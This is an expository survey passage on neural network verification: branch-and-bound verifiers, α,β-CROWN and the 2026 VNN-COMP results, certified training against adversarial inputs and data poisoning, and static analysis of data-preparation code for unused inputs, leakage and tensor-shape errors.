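| a ≤ 0 | y = q ≤ 2 | Proved |
| a ≥ 0 | a + b/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on the sign of b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | y = a ≤ 2 | Proved |

As in the SMT search, three final cases are enough. A network has finitely many ReLUs and is linear once the case of each ReLU is fixed, so the method always ends, provided the bounds on fully split cases are exact.

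Many tools use projected gradient descent to find counterexamples. It moves an input in the direction that brings the output toward a violation fastest, and returns the input to the allowed region whenever it leaves. For the false claim y ≤ 1.5, the search could start at (0.5, 0.2), where y = 1. At that point y increases with x1, so the search could step to (0.8, 0.2), where y = 1.6.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 proves the property on the left half, where y is at most about 1.33, but leaves a bound of 2.67 on the right half. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4 on its two pieces, which completes the proof with three boxes.

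Splitting inputs can't prove every true claim. Splitting both ReLUs proves y ≤ 2, but splitting the inputs into boxes doesn't, however many boxes are used. At (1, 1), b is 0, so the second ReLU is unstable in any box containing that corner, and the bound there stays slightly above 2. Input splitting can prove claims that hold with a margin, but the number of boxes needed can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks, according to the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

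### One framework for the early verifiers

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. They also built a new method from the same parts, called BaBSB:

| Method | What it splits | How it bounds a case | How it finds counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs that it has repaired often | Linear constraints looser than Planet's triangles | By repairing values |
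| Planet | ReLUs | Triangles | Only by fixing every ReLU |
| BaBSB | The input range that seems to help most | Triangles, recomputed for every case | By random sampling |

On 188 ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex solved 79.26% with a two-hour limit per property. BaBSB solved 98.40% with a one-hour limit, and it reached Reluplex's success rate about a hundred times faster.

Much of the gain came from recomputing the triangles. Bunel and colleagues tested a version that split ReLUs and used triangles, as Planet does, but recomputed the triangles after each split, and it clearly outperformed Planet. In the running example, the old triangles still give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 on the box where x1 is at least 0.5, so the split would not improve the bound without new ones.

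Better bounds take longer to compute. BaBSB spent 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer subproblems. Choosing carefully which input range to split, instead of always halving the longest one, cut the number of subproblems by a factor of ten. Splitting inputs rather than ReLUs made little difference by itself. For every method tested, problems became harder with more inputs, wider layers and smaller margins.

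### The parts of α,β-CROWN

BaBSB calls a linear programming solver for every case, and such solvers are hard to run on graphics cards. α,β-CROWN replaces them with linear bound propagation, which consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, called λ in the previous section. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used gradients to tighten these bounds inside branch and bound and ran the computation on parallel hardware.

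The β accounts for split conditions, which plain bound propagation uses only to simplify the ReLUs and then discards. Suppose the search has reached the case a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0. Since a + b = 2·x1, x1 cannot be positive, but plain bound propagation still allows it to reach 1. The method may therefore fail to detect that a case contains no inputs, and remain undecided even after splitting every ReLU.

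Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add a multiple of each split condition to the bound. In this case, for any β1 and β2 that are not negative:

```
x1 ≤ x1 − β1·a − β2·b
```

This is sound because neither a nor b is positive. With β1 = β2 = ½, the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact bound. The tool adjusts the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every setting is sound.

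For a fixed set of neuron bounds, the best result that Wang and colleagues' method can reach equals that of the linear program. The method often finds tighter bounds than typical linear programming verifiers because it also optimises the bounds on neurons in earlier layers. On a common set of image-recognition problems, it was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. If it runs out of time, the weakest bound among the remaining cases is still valid for the whole problem.

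α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real run but not for every point in the approximation. The joint bound 2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2 from the previous section is an example. One of the tool's components, BICCOS, infers such inequalities from the branch-and-bound search itself.

Finally, the tool bounds thousands of cases in one batch of matrix multiplications, as described in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Li and colleagues put the number at tens of thousands when the tool splits input boxes. For some smaller networks, it instead passes a MILP with tight neuron bounds to Gurobi.

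### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent, and each team chooses a machine with or without a graphics card.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Finishing faster within the time limit earns no extra points. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which means a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

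Ladner and colleagues report results for 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in the regular track, so the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Tool | Main method | Score | Reported true | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Several domains, branch and bound | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
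| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with abstract bounds | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | Star sets and other domains | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | Abstract execution, branch and bound | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
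| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | Intervals, branch and bound | 0 | 254 | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 tools prove properties by computing over-approximations, and most of them combine these with splitting. The other, SobolBox, reports a property as true if its search finds no violating output, so its 204 results are not proofs. No tool relied mainly on a general SMT or MILP solver, although NeuralSAT uses a search method from SMT solvers and several tools use Gurobi for part of the work.

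NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it, partly because penalties for wrong answers left it with no points on two benchmarks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that each of the best verifiers solves instances that others cannot. For example, one benchmark in the extended track of the 2026 competition compares two versions of the ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT proved 40 properties there and found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found four.

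SuperSimple uses only basic techniques. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with optimised linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It decided 1,551 instances, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Both tools use the same bounding library, so much of the difference in proofs probably comes from α,β-CROWN's branch and bound and the techniques built around it.

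The gap would be smaller on a random selection of problems, because the proposers of some benchmarks removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. On one of these benchmarks, with networks that sort images into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. On a malware benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 121 and SuperSimple proved 120.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

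Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. In its first competition, its score was 97% of that of α,β-CROWN, which a large team had spent years developing. It received full marks on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, compared with 21 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Vibecheck combines the known techniques of bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP and optimised slopes. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as possibly new. Both also work on nnenum, so they had long experience with verifiers. The result is therefore strong evidence that experts can now build a leading verifier quickly, but weaker evidence that AI tools have improved the underlying methods.

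### Progress since 2020

α,β-CROWN won the second competition in 2021 and was first again in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The number of tools running on a machine with a graphics card rose from four to ten, and PyRAT was among those that switched.

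Scores from different years are not comparable, because they depend on the other entrants and the benchmarks change. Results on the ACAS Xu networks are a better measure of progress. In the 2017 comparison, Reluplex failed on about a fifth of the properties when given two hours for each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all decided all 186 when given 116 seconds for each. Better hardware explains part of the improvement, since the earlier experiments used a single processor core.

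The methods are also still improving. Kaulen and colleagues describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. In proofs that neural controllers are stable, it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The total number of instances decided depends heavily on safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances and more than half of those that SuperSimple decided. Its networks have 128 hidden ReLUs and classify sentences that a language model has converted into 30 numbers each. A proof covers a box of such numbers, but not the language model that produced them.

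The image benchmarks include bigger networks, up to VGG-16 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of that network, but some allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision Transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of unmodified images correctly. No benchmark contains a full language model. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify, but still includes properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds.

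Networks that control a physical system over many steps are also outside VNN-COMP's main scope. Some benchmarks include a system's dynamics, but they check conditions on a single step. Sasaki and colleagues explain that a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, compares tools on the behaviour of whole closed loops. Neither the regular nor the extended track of VNN-COMP covers data preparation or training code.

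Entrants also strongly influence what the competition measures. They vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, alone or with others. On one of these, about the stability of a neural controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties. Teams may also tune their tools for each benchmark, so a user with a new network may get worse results. The organisers' ideas for future competitions include less tuning and a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress.

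## Guarantees built into training

How a network is trained can affect the difficulty of verifying it as much as the choice of verifier does. In the MIPVerify experiments, an adversarially trained network took almost 40 times as long to verify as a network with the same structure and certified training.

### The worst-case loss

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is for an example x with correct answer t. Robust training uses the largest loss within distance ε of each example:

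```
minimise over θ:  the average over (x, t) of
                  max { L(f_θ(x'), t) : x' within ε of x }
```

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so training has to approximate it. Adversarial training searches for a high-loss input by projected gradient descent and uses the loss at that input, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound.

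Lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss far enough guarantees that this loss is low. Adversarial training lowers only a lower bound, which gives no guarantee because a stronger attack may find a worse input. Networks trained this way resist most attacks in practice, but it is hard to prove with a verifier that they are robust.

### One step of interval training

In the running example, suppose the correct answer at (0.7, 0) is "high", which requires y ≥ 1, and let ε be 0.15. The loss is ln(1 + e^(1−y)), the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes. One training step goes like this:

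1. Propagate the box. An affine layer with weights W and bias b turns a box with centre c and radius r into one with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Here a and b both have centre 0.7 and radius 0.3, so they lie between 0.4 and 1. The ReLUs change nothing, and y lies between 0.8 and 2.
2. Take the worst output for the correct answer, y = 0.8.
3. Compute the loss, which is 0.80. The true worst case is y = 1.1, with a loss of 0.64, and the loss at (0.7, 0) itself is 0.51.
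4. Differentiate through the bounds. If a = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the lower bound on a is 0.7·w1 − 0.15·(|w1| + |w2|). Raising w1 from 1 raises this bound, while raising w2 from 1 lowers it. Gradient descent therefore increases w1 and shrinks w2, and it does the same to the sizes of the weights in b.

With a step size of 0.5 and a fixed output layer, one training step increases the weights on x1 from 1 to 1.15 and shrinks those on x2 in magnitude from 1 to 0.96. This raises the lower bound on y from 0.8 to 0.98. A second step raises it above 1, which is enough to prove robustness with intervals.

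The original network was already robust at this distance, but interval analysis could prove it only up to 0.1. Training made the network easier to verify with intervals, but also less responsive to x2, which would reduce its accuracy if x2 carried useful information.

The method needs a fast verifier because it computes bounds for every example on every pass through the data. MIPVerify averaged 3.5 seconds per image on the faster of those two networks, and at that rate one pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST would take more than two days. The verifier must also be differentiable, since an answer of "proved" or "not proved" doesn't show which way to change the weights. Interval bounds meet both conditions because they need only two matrix multiplications per affine layer and some simple operations that have derivatives almost everywhere.

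### From linear programs to intervals

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used the same triangle relaxation as Planet. Because solving a linear program for every example would have been too slow, they used the dual problem, in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound, and found a good solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified network. An MNIST classifier trained this way had a proved error of less than 5.8% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A concurrent method by other researchers, limited to two-layer networks, could guarantee only an error of at most 35%.

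Wong and Kolter also suggested using the bounds after deployment to flag any input whose classification might change within distance ε. This catches every adversarial example within that distance of a training or test image, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) describes DiffAI, a system that trains networks using abstract domains, including intervals and a hybrid of intervals and zonotopes. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) reports using DiffAI to train networks as large as ResNet-34.

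Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that simple interval bounds could outperform more sophisticated methods. They began training with the ordinary loss and a perturbation radius of 0, then gradually increased both the radius and the weight on the interval loss. Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but this schedule let the network adapt until the bounds were tight.

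### Why looser bounds can train better

This success was surprising, because tighter bounds prove more about any given network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bounds, for pixel changes of up to 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, by how many images each method could certify as the radius grew:

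| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (zonotopes, with intervals at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals, with CROWN for the last layer) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bounds | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter method could never do worse. Since hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, its lower score must come from the search for good weights. They find that some bounds hinder this search because they jump as the weights change, and some because they are so sensitive to the weights that the optimiser gets stuck in poor solutions.

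DeepPoly's bounds jump because it chooses between two lower lines for each unstable ReLU. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the network max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. If w is just below 0, DeepPoly's lower bound on the output is 1. If w is just above 0, DeepPoly switches to the other line and the bound drops to about 0. The interval bound is 1 in both cases.

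Balauca and colleagues remove the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 90.04% to 91.88%, compared with 91.23% for ordinary interval training. The gain over intervals is small, but it supports the view that the optimiser was the problem. Intervals still dominate in practice, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes them as the core of all recent leading methods.

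In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues explain why interval training reduces accuracy. They divide the width of the smallest box that contains the outputs by the width of the box computed with intervals. Near (0.7, 0) in the running example, this ratio is 0.5, because the effects of x2 through a and b cancel in the network but add up in the intervals. For two linear layers, the ratio is 1 only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix can then be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

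Interval training pushes networks close to this restrictive condition. Mao and colleagues also found that a network can be robust without coming so close to it, which suggests using intervals more sparingly.

### Mixing attacks and intervals

Two methods combine adversarial and interval training:

- SABR finds a bad input by an attack and propagates only a small box around it. The box's radius is a fraction λ of ε.
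- MTL-IBP uses the weighted average (1 − α)·(adversarial loss) + α·(interval loss).

At (0.7, 0) in the running example, the adversarial loss is 0.64 and the interval loss is 0.80. SABR with λ = ⅓ could use a box of radius 0.05 around (0.6, 0), which gives y ≥ 1 and a loss of 0.69. MTL-IBP with α = ½ gives a loss of 0.72.

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can both be lower than the true worst-case loss, because SABR's small box leaves out most of the region and MTL-IBP gives part of the weight to an attack that may miss the worst input. The final guarantee is still sound because a verifier checks the full region after training.

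In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduce MTL-IBP and argue that the key feature of both methods is a single setting that moves smoothly from the adversarial to the interval loss. In MTL-IBP this setting is α, and its best value was between 0.001 and 0.01 for small changes to an image and about 0.5 for larger ones. They also found that, contrary to a common assumption, a closer estimate of the worst-case loss did not reliably produce a better network. The best networks came from overestimates for small changes and underestimates for larger ones.

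### The accuracy cost

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius would change the classification. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to 2 steps out of 255.

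| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| SABR, 2022 | 79.52% | 62.57% | 52.00% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP, 2023 | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The SABR results come from *Certified Training* (2022), the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, and the others from De Palma and colleagues. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the best of these networks makes many more mistakes on unmodified images. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed since 2022, although standard accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points.

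Poor tuning explains part of the loss in standard accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for the best settings of four methods and compared them across the range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 percentage points of standard accuracy over the best earlier results. One reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary to the certified loss. At 8/255, the older methods performed about as well as the newer ones.

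Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, the results were always worse, so published figures are somewhat too optimistic.

A different architecture may help more at large radii. De Palma and colleagues list SortNet, a network designed to be robust, with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is about 5 points higher than that of any method in the table, but SortNet does worse than MTL-IBP at 2/255 and on larger image datasets. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder dataset, the best certified accuracy in their comparison was only 13.30% at 1/255.

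The verifier also limits certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about six MTL-IBP networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For the 2/255 network in the table, 6.58% of the images timed out, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so it may be more robust. At 8/255, only 1.34% timed out, so a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy very little.

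To encourage faster verifiers, the competition turned 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out, into a benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues argue that training should also aim for networks that take little compute to verify. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change how the methods compared. For SABR at 2/255, the lower limit cut the total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours.

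### Proofs about poisoned training data

Certified training protects against changes to the inputs of a trained network. An attacker may instead poison the training data, for example by adding mislabelled examples. A proof against poisoning has to cover every model that training could have produced from the possible datasets.

In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) used abstract interpretation to prove that decision-tree learning is robust to data poisoning. They assume that an attacker may have added up to n examples, so the clean dataset is the given one with up to n examples removed. For 1,000 examples and n = 10, there are more than 10²³ possible clean datasets. Their tool, Antidote, represents them all by the given dataset and the number n, and runs the tree-learning algorithm on this representation.

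Suppose a leaf contains 90 "high" and 10 "low" examples, and up to 5 of them may be poisoned. The true share of "high" is then between 85/95 and 90/95, or about 89% to 95%, so the leaf predicts "high" whichever examples were poisoned. The choice of tests in the tree is harder to analyse, because removing a few examples can change which test is best, so Antidote keeps every test that might be best. If all the resulting trees agree on an input, no attack of that size could have changed the prediction.

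*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes bounds on a neural network's weights by tracking the effects of a possible poisoning attack through the forward and backward passes of training. These bounds contain all the weights the attack could have produced.

Suppose training uses batches of 10 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, and limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.2, and so changes a weight by at most 0.02. In the next step, even the gradients of unchanged examples are uncertain, because they depend on the weights. With interval arithmetic, the range of each weight never shrinks from one step to the next, so long training runs tend to give weak guarantees.

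The last stage is to analyse the network with a range for each weight. In the running example, suppose the weights on p and q could each be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 after training. At (0.7, 0), y then lies between 1.26 and 1.54, so the answer is "high" whatever the attacker did. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation to find an upper bound on the loss of every network whose weights lie within ranges like these.

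*FullCert* (2024) certifies training and prediction together. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also covers unlearning (removing an example's influence from a model) and differential privacy (limiting how much a model can reveal about any one person's data). All these guarantees hold only if the amount of wrong data stays within a set limit. A faulty preparation script can corrupt every example, which would exceed any useful limit.

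## Static analysis of data preparation and pipeline code

A provably robust network can still be useless if a script dropped or mixed up its training data, yet few formal methods address data preparation.

Analysts often write preparation code for a single dataset and run it only a few times, so proving it correct seems hardly worth the effort. Gerstl, Sihler and Tichy (2026) say in *Inferring the Shape of Data Frames in R Programs using Abstract Interpretation* that most of these analysts are researchers and data scientists with no background in software engineering. The code also depends on undocumented facts about the data, such as which columns a file contains.

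A wrong but plausible result is worse than a crash. As Urban and Müller (2018) point out in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, it gives no sign of a mistake. Their example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which used data from 44 countries and reported that median growth was about one percentage point lower in countries with public debt above roughly 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the paper widely, and critics say it led to unjustified austerity. The economists Herndon, Ash and Pollin later found that a spreadsheet error had left out five countries, as Rui Ferreira recounts in work on detecting such errors. Nothing in the output revealed this error, which was only one of the paper's flaws.

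### Unused input data

Urban and Müller designed an analysis that finds input data a program ignores. An input is unused if every result the program can produce remains possible whatever value that input has. Their example decides whether a student has passed three subjects, with a bonus that can make up for a fail in maths or science:

```
1  passing = True
2  if not english: english = False    # should set passing
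3  if not math:    passing = bonus
4  if not math:    passing = bonus    # should test science
```

The analysis tracks whether the final result may depend on each variable. It gives every variable one of four abstract values: used, not used, used only outside the current block, or used outside it but overwritten here. It starts with the output, `passing`, and works backwards:

- Line 4 copies `bonus` into `passing`, so `bonus` is used. Whether this happens depends on `math`, so `math` is used too.
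- Line 3 is the same and adds nothing.
- Line 2 changes only `english`, which no later line needs, so its condition has no effect on the result.
- Line 1 overwrites `passing`.

The analysis reports that `english` and `science` are unused. A simpler analysis from compiler design treats every variable in a condition as used, so it reports `science` but misses `english`.

For lists, the analysis divides the positions into segments and gives each segment its own value. In a second example, a loop over a list of grades starts at position 1 instead of 0. The analysis reports that the program never uses the first grade, a mistake similar to leaving countries out of an average.

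The analysis over-approximates the inputs that a program uses, so any input it reports as unused is in fact unused, provided that the program terminates. But it can miss unused inputs, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the program uses all its data. The user also has to decide whether an unused input is a mistake. If the input is a person's sex, for example, fairness may require the program to ignore it.

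Urban and Müller's prototype, Lyra, accepts a limited subset of Python. Ferreira built another prototype for Infer, Facebook's static analyser. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) extended the analysis from whether an input affects the result to how much it does, which could reveal inputs with far more or less influence than the developers expected.

### Assumptions about the input

A program can also fail because the data is not what the code expects. In *Static Analysis for Data Science*, Urban (2024) gives the example of nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases missing from England's official figures in 2020. According to press reports, a laboratory's file had more rows than an Excel spreadsheet can hold, and Excel cut off the extra rows.

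*What Programs Want* (2020) presents an analysis that infers from a program's code the conditions its input data must meet. The analysis tracks how the program reads and uses the data, using abstract values that describe the data's structure and contents. For example, if a script divides the third field of each row by the fourth, every row must have at least four fields, the third and fourth must be numbers, and the fourth must not be 0. A user can check a new file against these conditions before running the script, and any violation raises an alarm. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a file that meets them may still contain wrong numbers.

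Gerstl and colleagues track the shape of tables in R, a language for statistics. For each table, the abstract value consists of the columns that must exist, the columns that may exist, and ranges for the numbers of columns and rows. One of their examples works like this:

| Step | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Create the table | id, age, score | 4 |
| Keep people older than 20 | id, age, score | 0 to 4 |
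| Add a level based on the score | id, age, score, level | 0 to 4 |
| Keep id, age and level | id, age, level | 0 to 4 |
| Print the mean score | Alarm: "score" cannot exist | – |

The two sets of columns are the same here. They would differ if the script added "level" only under some condition, because "level" might then exist but would not be guaranteed to.

Gerstl and colleagues tested their tool on 78 scripts that they could run. The table shapes it inferred always covered the real ones, but it recognised only 72% of the tables as tables. They then analysed 33,314 real scripts and found 40 with potentially invalid accesses. The tool inferred some limit on the shape for 42.1% of table operations, or 58.7% when it could also read the data files, so much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the code itself rather than from missing files.

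### Data leakage

Developers test a model on data it did not see in training. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data influences training, or when the training and test data are not independent for some other reason. The measured accuracy is then higher than the accuracy the model achieves in use.

*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) defines training and test data as independent if changing any single input row affects at most one of them. Suppose a script rescales a column containing 3, 9, 9 and 9 so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest 1, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1. The first two rows are for training and the last two for testing. If the first value changes from 3 to 9, all four values are equal and the result is 0, 0, 0, 0, so a change to one training row has changed both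 test rows. If the script splits the column first and rescales each half separately, the same change affects only the training half.

The analysis detects this mistake in the following program, a simplified version of one of their examples, without the labels and with 1,000 rows:

```
1  data  = read("credit.csv")
2  X     = data[["Age", "Amount"]]
3  X     = normalize(X)
4  test  = X[0:250]        # rows 0 to 249
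5  train = X[250:1000]     # rows 250 to 999
6  fit(train); score(test)
```

For each variable, the analysis tracks which parts of the input file it depends on. The abstract value contains a set of source columns, an interval of source rows and a flag called "tainted", which shows that an operation may have mixed information from different rows:

| Line | Variable | Source columns | Source rows | Tainted |
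|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | data | All | 0 and up | No |
| 2 | X | Age, Amount | 0 and up | No |
| 3 | X | Age, Amount | 0 and up | Yes |
| 4 | test | Age, Amount | 0 and up | Yes |
| 5 | train | Age, Amount | 0 and up | Yes |

After line 3, every row of X depends on the smallest and largest values in the whole table. Selecting 250 rows does not remove this dependence, so the analysis keeps the full interval for tainted data. At line 6, the analysis raises an alarm because the training and test data share source rows. If the split came before the normalisation, `test` would depend only on rows 0 to 249 and `train` only on rows 250 to 999.

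Intervals can also cause false alarms. If a script used even rows for training and odd rows for testing, the two intervals would overlap even though the sets share no rows.

Most data preparation and pipeline code is in notebooks, whose code cells users can run in any order. *A Static Analysis Framework for Data Science Notebooks* (Subotić, Milikić and Stojić) introduced NBLyzer, a Microsoft tool that analyses the possible orders. The order matters for leakage because a user may skip the cell that splits the data and then train on all of it.

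Urban and colleagues added their analysis to NBLyzer and ran it on 2,111 notebooks from four competitions on Kaggle, a data science website. It raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them correct, a precision of 93%:

| Cause | Correct alarms | Notebooks | Found by NBLyzer's earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted data | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Overlapping rows | 15 | 11 | 0 |

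In one notebook, the training and test data overlapped because the training data ended at the row numbered `split` and the test data began at the same row. Both false alarms occurred because two operations have the same name but only one of them mixes rows. Over 99% of the analyses took less than a second per notebook, fast enough to run while someone is writing code.

Nobody counted the leaks that the tool missed, so the 93% does not show what share of leaks it finds. The method's soundness proof covers a small model language, not Python. The tool ignores cases where two names refer to the same table, which occurred in 0.5% of the notebooks. It also relies on a list of library functions that mix rows, and can miss a leak if such a function is not on the list.

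*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a static data-flow analysis that also covers multi-test leakage, in which developers repeatedly use the same test data to choose between models. *scicode-lint* (2026) reports that this analysis was 92.9% accurate on its validation set and that its developers applied it to over 100,000 Kaggle notebooks. Accuracy also counts cases where a tool correctly raises no alarm, so this figure is not comparable with NBLyzer's precision.

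Similar checks are now available in code editors. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) presents a plugin for PyCharm that finds leaks in Python code and suggests repairs. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a version for notebooks in VS Code that can also edit the code to remove a leak.

### Tensor shapes

Training code works with tensors, which are numeric arrays with any number of dimensions. Many operations work only if their input tensors have compatible shapes, and a mismatch can stop a training run after hours of computation.

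*A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network Training Code* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) introduced PyTea, which looks for tensor shape errors in PyTorch programs. It tracks the shape of every tensor along each path through the program. The abstract value is a symbolic shape such as B × 784, where B is the unknown number of images in a batch. PyTea also collects the conditions each operation requires. Multiplying a B × 784 tensor by a 784 × 120 matrix gives B × 120. If the next matrix is 80 × 10, the multiplication requires 120 to equal 80, so PyTea raises an alarm. For less obvious conditions, it uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any allowed input could violate them.

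Some errors appear only at the end of a pass through the data. With 60,000 images in batches of 64, the last batch has only 32, and code that expects exactly 64 will crash. PyTea finds this error without knowing the dataset's size, because it analyses the training loop once for a full batch and once for a smaller one.

Branches are harder to handle. A network with 24 blocks that each randomly apply or skip a layer has about 16 million paths. If both branches of a block produce the same tensor shape and have no side effects, PyTea needs to follow only one of them.

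Jhoo and colleagues tested PyTea on 11 official PyTorch example projects. It handled six without changes and three after they bypassed complicated data preparation, but it failed on two that rely on other libraries. Each successful analysis took less than three seconds. PyTea also found a real error in one project, which assumed that every image file was in colour. Jhoo and colleagues call the tool a bug-finder rather than a verifier because it can, in principle, miss errors. For example, it does not track the values in a tensor, even though these sometimes determine the shape of another.

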